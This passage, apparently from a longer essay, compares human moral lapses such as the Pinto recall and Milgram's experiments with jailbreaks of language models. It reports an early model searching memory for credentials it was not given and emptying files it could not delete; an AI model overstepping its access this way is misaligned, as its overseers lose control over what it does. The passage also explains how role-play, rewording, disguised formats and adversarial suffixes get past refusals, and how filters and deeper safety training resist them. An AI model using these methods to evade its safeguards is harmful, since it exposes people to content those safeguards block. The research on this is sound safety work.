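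An easier experiment could use Okamoto and colleagues' deadline, which worked on every model. The certified supplier would be able to deliver in time in half the trials and not in the other half. A model that weighed the employee's needs against the rule should break the rule mainly when the certified supplier would be late. A model that had merely learned that people cut corners when somebody is in a hurry should break it about as often either way.

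## The Ford Pinto recall and safety-trained chatbots: norms outweighed and norms never triggered

The purchasing assistants usually mentioned the rule they were breaking, but people can also break a norm without thinking of it. Dennis Gioia, later a management professor, believes he did this in the 1970s. He coordinated vehicle recalls at Ford and twice voted against recalling the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when the car was hit from behind.

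### A recall coordinator who saw no moral question

In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, Gioia (1992) writes that before he joined Ford in 1972, he had demonstrated against the Vietnam War and attacked businesses in his MBA classes for their disdain for society. When he took the job, he told puzzled friends that he could change more from the inside. A year later he was tracking reports of safety problems and making the first recommendation about possible recalls. He inherited about 100 recall campaigns already under way.

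Ford had developed the Pinto in about 25 months, compared with an industry average of 43. Its engineers had to keep the car under $2,000 and 2,000 pounds. In crash tests at about 31 miles an hour, the fuel tanks ruptured in eight of the eleven cars, and the other three had all been modified to protect the tank. One possible fix would have cost $11 a car, but Ford did not make it. Gioia did not know about these tests when the first reports of fires reached him.

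Gioia looked for failures that were frequent or had a cause he could trace, and the few Pinto reports met neither criterion. One report included photographs of a Pinto in which several people had died. It disturbed him, but he filed it without marking it as special. Later he saw a burned-out Pinto at a Ford depot, felt immediate revulsion, and soon put the case up for review. His colleagues wondered why he had bothered, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

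When the crash tests became known inside Ford, Gioia's office looked at the case again. It compared the Pinto with rival small cars and found the Pinto was the worst, but not by much. Gioia again voted against a recall. He left Ford in 1975. In 1978 the federal safety agency declared the car defective, and Ford recalled the 1971 to 1976 models.

Gioia writes that before he went to Ford, he would have argued that the company had an ethical duty to recall the car, and he now teaches his students that it did. But he remembers no strong ethical overtones to the decision while he was there.

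### Scripts and ethical fading

Gioia explains that he was following a script, a mental pattern for recognizing a situation and deciding how to respond. He had too many cases to think about each one afresh, so he compared each report with the pattern of a typical recall and moved on if it did not fit. Ethics was not part of the pattern. He had also trained himself not to feel much. Early in the job he woke at night wondering whether he had left someone at risk, but this soon stopped. He argues that his values were real, but that he had learned them in general terms and never learned to apply them to a file of accident reports.

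Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, describe a similar process, in which the moral side of a decision fades from view and the person decides on other grounds. They attribute it to self-deception and list four things that make it easier. One is euphemism. Ford's legal office had forbidden staff to use the word "problem" publicly, so they wrote "condition" instead. Another is the slippery slope. Gioia had already dismissed hundreds of similar reports before those on the Pinto arrived. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, extend the idea to negotiators who behave unethically without intending to.

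Putting a price on an act can have the same effect. *Stumbling into bad behavior*, a 2011 essay by Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel reposted by Almendron, describes an experiment in which people who faced a modest fine for breaking an agreement cheated more than people who faced none. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel conclude that the fine turned an ethical decision into a financial one. Whoever wrote a Ford memo on fuel-tank fires certainly knew that people would die, but did something similar by comparing the $137 million cost of the fix with $49.5 million in benefits, counting each of 180 deaths as $200,000.

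Gioia is easier to excuse if he was following a script, because he may never have seen the moral question. Tenbrunsel and Messick call ethical fading an "internal con game", which suggests that a person has at least glimpsed what he hides from himself. Gioia wrote his article some 17 years after leaving Ford, and overlooking a danger is easier to forgive than seeing it and voting against a recall. In an account by the University of Notre Dame, Tenbrunsel says that people expect to behave ethically, fail to, and afterwards believe that they did. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) reviews evidence that people disown acts that reflect badly on them. Gioia had also spent years studying scripts by the time he wrote, so a script was the explanation he was most likely to find.

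To his credit, he raises many of these doubts himself. He considers that his values may have been bluster, or that he was afraid of losing his job, and admits that his analysis may look self-serving. His best evidence is that he owned a Pinto the whole time and even sold it to his sister, which he would hardly have done if he had secretly thought it was a firetrap. But this is better evidence of what he believed about the car than of his conscience. If he thought the Pinto was about as safe as other small cars, he was mistaken about a fact, as Donna Summers was when she believed the caller was a policeman.

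The case is also a doubtful example of a situational override. Gioia kept his general principles, but his view of the Pinto did not change back as soon as he left Ford. For several years after he began teaching the case, he still thought he had voted correctly.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) made a similar distinction in *Jailbroken* between norms that are outweighed and norms that are never triggered. They use the term "competing objectives" for cases where a model's training to follow instructions and continue text conflicts with its training to refuse. For example, when a harmful request is presented as a lesson, the model may still have reason to refuse, but its training to help a student pushes it to comply.

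Mismatched generalisation occurs when a request lies outside what safety training covered but within what the model can do. The first stage of training uses far more varied text than safety training, so a model can understand many kinds of request that nobody taught it to refuse. It might therefore answer a request written in an unusual style but refuse the same request in plain English.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3, which have all since been superseded. They used 32 requests based on the developers' safety tests and 317 others that both GPT-4 and Claude had refused when asked plainly, so those two models had already shown the norm on the 317. Attacks designed around the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the requests. The test counted any on-topic reply as a success, even if the information was wrong.

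They argued that larger models would not solve either problem. Competing objectives arise from what developers reward, so a larger model trained the same way has the same conflict. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of request, and safety training has to cover those too.

Researchers still use both terms but have become less sure that the two can be separated. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) called them a prominent hypothesis and tried to refine it by asking which kinds of text each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that models can resist individually. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) suggests that both mechanisms probably operate at once in practice.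 If so, it makes more sense to ask how much each contributed to a jailbreak than to assign the jailbreak to one of them.

### Sorting the human cases

Most of Milgram's obedient participants look like cases of competing objectives. Their distress suggests that the norm was active and their obligation to the experimenter outweighed it. Captain Nöll, who hoped the written order would never come, is an even clearer case.

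Gioia's handling of the first reports looks like mismatched generalisation. He had formed his principles in classrooms and at demonstrations, and the reports on his desk looked nothing like the wrongs he had learned to recognise. The nurses and the seminarians running late who noticed nothing wrong also fit this pattern, although others in the same position did notice. The same situation can therefore outweigh the norm in one person and fail to trigger it in another.

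Gioia's case is less like a jailbreak than it seems, because his work changed him gradually. Over months of dismissing reports, he learned what to ignore and what not to feel, which is more like retraining a model than giving it a misleading prompt.

His first vote is hard to classify. If the norm was never triggered, it is strange that the burned car revolted him and that he asked for a review. If something outweighed the norm, we would expect him to remember being torn, but he does not. The revulsion may have been horror at the sight rather than a moral response, as some of the nausea at Józefów may have been. Or the norm may have influenced him when he asked for the review and stopped doing so when his colleagues went through the usual criteria. He may also have been torn and forgotten it. His memory alone cannot show which explanation is right, though minutes of the meeting might help.

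### Recognising harm and refusing

Researchers can examine a model more directly, because they can record its internal activity as it responds. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in its prompt, the model computes long lists of numbers. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

d = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

The result, d, is called a direction. Researchers can test whether it affects what the model does by adding it to the model's activity or removing it. Arditi and colleagues used this method in 2024 to find a direction for refusal. When they removed it, models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, models refused harmless ones.

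Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harm separately from this refusal direction. At the end of the user's request, the model's activity depended mainly on whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, its activity depended mainly on whether the model was about to refuse.

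To confirm that the harmfulness and refusal directions were different, Zhao and colleagues followed harmless requests with a question asking whether they could cause harm. Models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No". A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong post about the work, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction might only produce the words models use to refuse. They also reported that the harmfulness direction varies with the type of risk, so a model may have several notions of harm.

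Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of the test cases in which persuasion had got past the model's refusals, compared with 17.8% for a separate model built to spot harmful content. Persuaded models could therefore recognise the harm in many requests that they answered. Researchers needed such cases to separate recognising harm from being about to refuse.

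A model that still recognises harm may no longer hold the norm. Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal, so the signal can remain after the model stops refusing. Such a model may be like Kelly's basketball fan, who merely knows the rules. A link between recognising harm and refusing would be better evidence that the norm survived.

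### Where the link fails

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three kinds of successful jailbreak in two small models, and then looked at the models' activity as they wrote their answers:

| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal after reading | Refusal signal after reading | Harm signal while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
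| Disguising it in another format | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Role-play resembles Milgram's experiment because the model recognises the harm but still complies. A disguised request resembles Gioia's first reports because neither the harm signal nor the refusal signal appears before the answer begins. Rewording is harder to classify because the model showed signs of refusing without recognising harm, and then answered. This is difficult to explain if the refusal signal determines whether a model refuses.

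Chua and colleagues defined the harm direction for answers by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so harmful answers were likely to show a strong harm signal. The similarity between this direction and the one they found in the prompt is more informative, because it suggests that the model represents harm in much the same way in requests and in its own answers.

They then trained the models so that harmful requests would activate both signals together and harmless requests would activate neither. The average success rate across four kinds of attack fell by a factor of more than four in both models, and neither model refused more harmless requests than before. Apparently, the models could already recognise much of the harm but needed a better connection between recognising it and refusing.

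Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined where role-play breaks this connection. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same format, and measured the difference in the model's activity between the two, first when asked plainly (r) and then inside a role-play (δ). They used this score:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. A score near 1 means the original difference remains at full strength, and a score near 0 means it has almost gone. In successful jailbreaks, the score stayed high at the request but fell where the answer begins. When the researchers reversed selected internal changes that role-play had caused, the model refused again.

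Milgram's participants were often most distressed as they pressed the switch, whereas in the role-play jailbreaks the signal had weakened by the time the model began to answer. The model is more like someone who knows an act is wrong but does not connect that knowledge with what he is about to do than like someone who is torn. "Competing objectives" may be a misleading name for some of these jailbreaks if the safety norm has lost much of its force before the answer starts.

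### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Refusal can be fragile even when it works. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the reply follows from that opening. If the reply opens without one, safety training does little to make the model refuse later.

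*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces this to how models write, with each token continuing the text so far. Training can prevent a harmful answer by changing only how the reply begins, so it puts little pressure on the model to learn to stop partway through. Milgram's participants also found it hard to stop once they had started, but a model's tendency to continue text is enough to explain the same difficulty.

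Models seem to still have the knowledge they need to stop partway through an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models refused more strongly when the marker that opens the assistant's turn was inserted again mid-answer than when only the prompt was checked. Developers can also train safety to last further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as a standard one. Between the 20th and the 100th token, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method.

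Qi and colleagues found that deeper training protected models against some common attacks, but co-author Prateek Mittal says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that it is not enough on its own. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow. It proposes having the model assess the conversation before it decides, so that the refusal no longer depends on the opening words.

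### Is there anything like guilt?

A harm signal that persists during the act can be compared to guilt. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, for its new model Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers had separated the model's activity into patterns and labelled each one by the kinds of text that activated it most. In one training task, an early version of the model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it was considering emptying them, a pattern labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

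In another case, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given, though nobody had tried to jailbreak it. Patterns related to security risks grew stronger as it went on. Anthropic speculates that the aim of completing the user's task outweighed the risk, which would make this a case of competing objectives without an attacker. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model represented the search as wrong, rather than merely unsafe.

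When researchers greatly amplified a pattern for unsafe code, the model stopped searching and refused. In some other settings, moderately amplifying such a pattern made the bad action more likely. Anthropic interprets this to mean that weak amplification mainly activates the idea of the action, while strong amplification also activates its bad associations, which can stop the model from acting. In Bandura's theory, anticipated guilt can stop a person in a similar way.

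The researchers also found that amplifying calm, pleasant emotions made destructive actions more likely, while amplifying frustration or paranoia made the model deliberate more and do less damage. This is at least consistent with Gioia's view that muting his emotions had made him overlook the Pinto. All these experiments used early versions of the model, and labels such as "guilt" are the researchers' interpretations of patterns.

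*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identified patterns for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that some of them influenced its behaviour. The pattern for "guilty" became active when a user wrote that they had forgotten their mother's birthday. A guilt pattern can therefore reflect somebody else's guilt, so its activity does not show that the model is blaming itself. The researchers found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, though it can draw on earlier parts of the conversation. They stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

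Human guilt lasts, sometimes for decades in people with moral injury, and it often leads people to make amends. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether models' apologies lead to similar behaviour. They told pairs of agents running on the same model how a round of a game had gone. Each agent gained by betraying the other, but both did better if both cooperated than if both betrayed. The agents could then apologise, and in one version offer compensation, before choosing again.

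The apologies did not reliably predict what the models did next. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other agent had taken advantage of it, then went on betraying even when the other agent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both agents had cooperated. After one agent had betrayed the other, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude or Mistral.

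People also apologise without changing, so this does not set models apart. The experiment also gave the models little to feel guilty about, because the researchers had made up the earlier betrayals and ended the game after one more choice. A closer test would let a model do some harm itself early in a long task, and later give it a chance to repair that harm at some sacrifice, without anyone mentioning the harm.

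## Meaningless strings that unlock a model

An adversarial suffix is a short piece of text that means nothing to a reader but makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Attackers find these strings by automated search. The jailbreaks described so far use something that a person might also respond to, such as a claimed profession, an expert's name or a role to play. Adversarial suffixes are the hardest jailbreaks to compare with human lapses because they contain no reason, authority, example or story that could persuade a person.

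### What the strings do

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied 10,000 such strings for each of four small or mid-sized models. They made each string for one of 100 harmful questions, but the strings often worked on other questions too, and some did so despite failing on their own. Similarity in meaning between two questions explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a string made for one also worked on the other. The strings that carried over best were mainly those that pushed the model's internal activity furthest from the pattern that accompanies refusal.

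A person who deceives someone has to fit the story to the request. The story about a stolen purse got Louise Ogborn searched, but it would not have persuaded anyone to reveal a password.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) gave a small Qwen model 128 harmful requests, each presented alone, followed by one of these strings, and followed by random text of the same length. The refusal signal stayed strong with the random text, but with the adversarial string it fell to about the level seen with harmless requests. The parts of the model that contribute most to refusal normally draw on the request, but with the adversarial string in place they drew mostly on the string.

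This makes the failure hard to classify in Wei and colleagues' terms. The string doesn't appeal to a competing aim, such as helping a student. Mismatched generalisation seems a better fit, since the string is unlike the examples in safety training. But the random text was just as strange and the model still refused, so strangeness alone doesn't explain the effect, at least for the one string and one model that Arditi and his co-authors examined.

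The lapse meets part of the definition of a situational override, since the model refuses before the string is added and again after it is removed. But it involves no motive or misunderstanding, whereas Milgram's participants felt an obligation to the experimenter and Donna Summers believed she was talking to a policeman.

### Altered images that also sway people

The closest human evidence comes from vision. A slight alteration to a photograph can make an image-recognition program mistake a cat for a dog, while a person notices at most some visual noise. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such alterations also affect people. They designed alterations to fool ten programs at once, then showed the altered pictures to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each and had them choose between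 two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, participants also saw pictures to which the same alteration had been added upside down, which looked equally noisy but hardly affected the programs.

People made more mistakes when the alterations were the right way up. When neither label was correct, as when a picture of an aeroplane had been altered towards "dog", more than half the time they chose the label the alteration favoured. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), apparently using the same data, later reported an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control (95% confidence interval).

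The alterations generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked, so Veerabadran and colleagues used a more sensitive test. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same picture, of an omelette for example, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, with no time limit. They made the same choice as the programs about 53% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With the smallest alteration, people in one experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a program that the researchers had not used to design the alterations.

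This effect is real but very different from a jailbreak. Nobody mistook the omelette for a cat, and participants made few errors when asked what a single altered picture showed. The alterations influenced a choice that had no right answer, whereas an adversarial string reverses a response the model would otherwise give reliably.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced much larger effects. They designed their alterations using networks trained on altered images to make them harder to fool. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. With alterations at the upper end of the range, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the alterations were aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations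 designed using an ordinary network had almost no effect.

However, the hardened networks seem to have worked by adding recognisable features. Someone who reports a dog after seeing dog-like shapes is responding to what is in the picture, even if it appeared only briefly. An adversarial string contains nothing a reader would recognise as a reason to comply.

Images that look like nonsense are a closer match. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone found that people could often guess which label a machine would give to such images, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance in better-controlled experiments. They argued that people seemed to be making educated guesses from features such as colour. Even when people guess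 the machine's label correctly, they are not being fooled by the image themselves.

### Blue eggs, illusions and drugs

The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that birds would sit on bright blue plaster eggs rather than their own. Some writers think junk food exploits people in the same way. These exaggerated stimuli look absurd to an outsider but still work on the animal. Adversarial strings may affect a model's refusal mechanism similarly. They are meaningless to a human reader, but they bring the model's activity close to the pattern for a harmless request.

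The comparison fails because the egg exaggerates a colour that birds already respond to, whereas nobody can say what feature of a harmless request the string exaggerates. People who overeat also enjoy the food, which gives them a reason of sorts.

Optical illusions work without any argument, and they usually persist after a person learns the trick. Two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but that person can trust the ruler and act accordingly. An illusion gives someone a false belief at most, so it is more like the telephone caller's lie than a string that conveys no belief. Elsayed and colleagues add that illusions don't generally look like small changes to natural images, and that no automated search produced them.

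Drugs and brain stimulation bypass a person's reasons. In Doris's example, a man declines a dinner invitation because he doubts his own restraint after a few drinks. But alcohol weakens many kinds of restraint and makes people clumsy, while an adversarial string can leave the model fluent and able to answer the request it would have refused. Magnetic stimulation is more precise than alcohol. *Network Controllability in the IFG Relates to Controlled Language Variability* (2017) linked its effects on performance in language tasks to how the stimulated region was connected to the rest of the brain, but the tasks did not involve moral norms. Drugs and magnets also act on the brain directly, as researchers do on a model when they remove its refusal signal, whereas a string reaches the model by the same route as any other text.

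Flashing lights may be the nearest human counterpart to these strings, because they carry no meaning but can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. A seizure leaves a person unable to do much, though, rather than making him agree to something he would normally refuse.

### The argument from access

None of these is a good match, but people may have similar weaknesses that nobody has found. Someone searching for a string that works on a model can examine its weights. Elsayed and colleagues point out that many methods of making deceptive images need this kind of access, which nobody has to a brain. The searcher can also try as often as necessary, because the model doesn't remember earlier attempts. With a person, a million attempts at five seconds each would take 58 days without sleep, and the person would get bored, become suspicious and remember earlier attempts.

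Researchers therefore search using a model that stands in for people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) considered it unfeasible to train an adversary directly on people, who respond too slowly to supply the many examples it needs. They instead trained it on a model of the choices that 484 people had made in a simple game. The adversary then played against 157 other people, who repeatedly chose between two squares that sometimes gave a reward. It decided when each square would give a reward, but had to assign the same number of rewards to both. It got people to choose its preferred square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

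Better stand-ins also give attackers more influence. Gaziv and colleagues could steer people's answers only with hardened networks. For *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), researchers trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in monkeys, then used it to alter human faces so that people and monkeys tended to classify them as monkey faces. Both results support the argument from access, because they show that people can seem less vulnerable than they are when nobody has a good enough model of them.

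The evidence from language is thinner. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people as they read 1,000 short sentences, and used the language model GPT-2 XL to predict how strongly a sentence would activate the brain's language regions. They then searched about 1.8 million sentences for those likely to produce very high or very low activity. In three new readers, the sentences chosen to produce high activity, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", raised it by 85.7% compared with ordinary sentences, and those chosen to produce low activity, such as "We were sitting on the couch", lowered it by 97.5%. In four other people, scanned with the sentences grouped by type, the increase was 12.9% and the decrease was 56.6%.

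They also had a computer alter sentences step by step, which often produced something like a list of unrelated words. These were the closest thing in the experiment to adversarial strings. They raised activity in the language regions by 57% in two readers but failed to lower it. The researchers measured only this activity, not beliefs or behavior. People already find odd sentences harder to read, so the result is weak evidence that some string of words could switch off a person's conscience.

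The stand-ins are also still poor copies of people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 images on which two hardened networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's answers at least 85% of the time. The four networks in the study predicted them 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, but their results were bound to average about 50% because one of the two networks had to be right about every image. A fairer test used 17 other hardened networks on the same images. They agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A search on these networks could therefore find weaknesses that people don't have and miss some that people do have.

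The argument from access is right that people may not be immune just because strings designed for machines fail on them. Elsayed and colleagues make the same point about images. People with time to look may be fundamentally harder to fool, or they may be just as vulnerable to alterations that nobody can yet design. But the argument gives no reason to believe that people's moral norms have such weaknesses. A person who refuses to hurt someone may be relying on sympathy, habit, fear of punishment and concern for his reputation, and a meaningless input would have to overcome all of them. By contrast, in the open models that Arditi and his co-authors studied, which had up to 72 billion weights, refusal seems to depend largely on a single signal.

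An undiscovered weakness also can't explain past lapses, because nobody at Józefów or Mount Washington used a meaningless string. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both the Elsayed and Veerabadran studies, is worried about future ones. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he takes the 2 to 3% bias in people's choices as a warning that AI could one day use a person's online history to generate video, sound and text that manipulate them. This would get around the problem of access, because companies already record how people respond to what they see. But such material would presumably work through what the person wants or fears, so it would be closer to the persuasion that Cialdini studied than to gibberish.

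### Filters and readable attacks

Adversarial strings have a weakness that persuasive messages lack, which is that they look like nonsense to a computer as well. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is to a language model. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

The perplexity is 10 if each token had a probability of one in ten, and 10,000 if each had a probability of one in ten thousand. The filter blocks text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes two other defences that leave the model unchanged. One rewrites the user's message, which tends to destroy a string that depends on its exact wording. The other uses a separate model, such as Llama Guard, to detect harmful content.

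People have a similar filter. A help-desk agent who heard a caller recite gibberish would ask him to repeat himself and would probably become more careful.

A perplexity filter does not catch attacks written in ordinary language. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluent attacks, and the filter flagged none of them, including the 346 that had succeeded. The filter's inventors had already warned that it would not catch prompts written by people, and the paper attributes the failure to how developers use the filter rather than to its design.

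Readable attacks are therefore probably the larger problem for companies that run their own models. They pass this kind of filter and don't require an automated search, and *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* reports that harmful requests in literary form get past the safety training of many models. Someone with a copy of the weights has little need for strings either, because further training can remove the refusals.

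It is less clear how the strongest current models, without a filter, would fare against these strings. On Meta's 2023 Llama 2 models, strings tailored to each request raised compliance from under 1% to between 28% and 36%, and the largest model was no safer than the smallest. Arditi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether attacks designed on open models would also work on closed ones. Ball and colleagues consider it well established that strings carry over between models, but they tested only open models with at most 13 billion weights.

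## Forewarning, inoculation and training against manipulation

A filter that looks for gibberish misses a well-written lie, and a help desk cannot turn away everyone with a plausible story, so another defence is to prepare the target in advance. Forewarning means telling people that somebody will try to persuade or deceive them. Inoculation also shows them a weakened form of the manipulation and a reply to it. Researchers call it prebunking when they use it against misinformation. Phishing drills, ethics courses for soldiers and the safety training of AI models all rely on the preparation carrying over to attacks that nobody rehearsed.

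### McGuire's truisms

The American social psychologist William McGuire took the idea of inoculation from medicine in the early 1960s. A child raised in a germ-free home may look healthy but fall ill at the first infection. McGuire suspected that beliefs nobody attacks are fragile for the same reason. He tested this on truisms his students had probably never heard anyone dispute, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal or that mental illness is not contagious.

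In a 1961 experiment with Demetrios Papageorgis, some students prepared by studying arguments for a truism. Others studied a few arguments against it, each with a refutation. Two days later they read an essay attacking the truism and rated their agreement with it on a 15-point scale:

| Preparation | Attack | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.6 |
| None | Yes | 6.6 |
| Supporting arguments | Yes | 7.4 |
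| Objections with refutations | Yes | 10.3 |

Supporting arguments hardly helped, but students who had seen objections refuted lost about two points instead of six. McGuire thought the objections made people feel their belief was threatened, which gave them a reason to defend it, and the refutations showed them how. In a further experiment, the protection held even when the attack used objections the students had not seen. This is the main reason to think inoculation could work against unfamiliar manipulation.

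In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the research that followed. Inoculation increased resistance by an average of 0.43 standard deviations compared with no preparation, so a typical inoculated person resisted better than about two thirds of unprepared people. Refuting different arguments from those in the attack protected people as well as refuting the same ones. Other parts of McGuire's theory had less support. People who felt more threatened did not resist significantly more. Protection stayed level at first and then declined after about two weeks, whereas McGuire had expected it to increase before it faded.

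Moral norms look like good candidates for inoculation, since few people have ever had to argue that it is wrong to strip-search a colleague. But McGuire's essays were meant to change a belief, whereas Captain Nöll and most of Milgram's distressed participants seem to have kept theirs and acted against it. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) came closer to that situation by testing messages meant to protect people's New Year resolutions against temptations to give up. The messages made people feel that their resolutions were under threat, but did not strengthen their attitudes, their confidence or their intention to keep going. These were all self-reported, so the study could have missed an effect on what people did, though it would be odd for a message to change that without changing their attitudes, confidence or intention.

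### Videos that teach people to spot manipulation

Recent inoculation research has mostly focused on misinformation. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos, each about a minute and a half long. Each video covered one manipulation technique, such as emotionally loaded language or false dichotomies (presenting two options as if there were no others). It warned viewers that someone might try to manipulate them, explained the technique and illustrated it with a harmless joke, in one case from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

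In the laboratory, people who had watched a video were better than a control group at recognising its technique in invented social media posts. The effects ranged from 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. Effects on what people were willing to share were smaller, between 0.10 and 0.22, and not significant for two of the five videos.

The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed some of these viewers a headline and asked which technique it used. A control group with similar demographics, which had not seen the videos, was asked too. Across 22,632 answers from both groups, the effect was h = 0.09, which would be an improvement of four or five percentage points if about half the control group had answered correctly. This was just below 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect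 worth caring about. Because people answered within a day of watching, the result doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

A common criticism is that these lessons make people distrust everything. Suppose someone flags 60% of false headlines as false, and 20% of true ones. After a lesson she flags 75% of the false ones, which looks like progress, but she now flags 35% of the true ones too. Signal detection theory separates these two changes with the formula

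d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Hits are the false headlines she flags, false alarms are the true headlines she flags, and z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Her d′ was 1.09 before the lesson and 1.06 after, so she became more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. If her false-alarm rate had stayed at 20%, her d′ would have risen to 1.52.

One such re-analysis found that two popular inoculation games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, mainly made people more inclined to call any headline false. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, found instead that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes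 this as a direct rebuttal of the earlier analysis, which covered only eight studies. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky worked on both that analysis and the YouTube videos. The dispute is not settled, because another team pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that prebunking did not improve discrimination.

It is also unclear whether people use what they learn. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that inoculated people believed misinformation less (by 0.36 standard deviations) but were not significantly less willing to share it. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, had people scroll through an imitation feed and watch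 the YouTube campaign's video on emotional language partway through, without asking them to look for manipulation. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every post in the feed had been written for earlier studies of that one technique. The effect disappeared when the feed contained real posts, or invented posts that used other techniques as well.

Real posts can be emotional without being manipulative, so we shouldn't expect a good lesson to put people off all of them. But this doesn't explain the result for the feed of invented posts with mixed techniques, where the manipulative posts were as blatant as before. People had learned to answer a question about manipulation, but apparently didn't check for it when nobody asked.

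### Asking employees for their keys

Misinformation studies mostly measure opinions about posts, but a Dutch study, *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullee, Montoya and colleagues, 2015), measured whether people gave in to a stranger. Thirty-one people posing as outsiders visited 118 employees in their offices and asked for their office keys. The researchers had warned a random half of the employees about social engineering beforehand, and 37.0% of those warned handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the rest. Half of the visitors also used authority to persuade, which made no significant difference. That is surprising given the Mount Washington case, though a visitor asking for a key can claim much less authority than a policeman investigating a theft.

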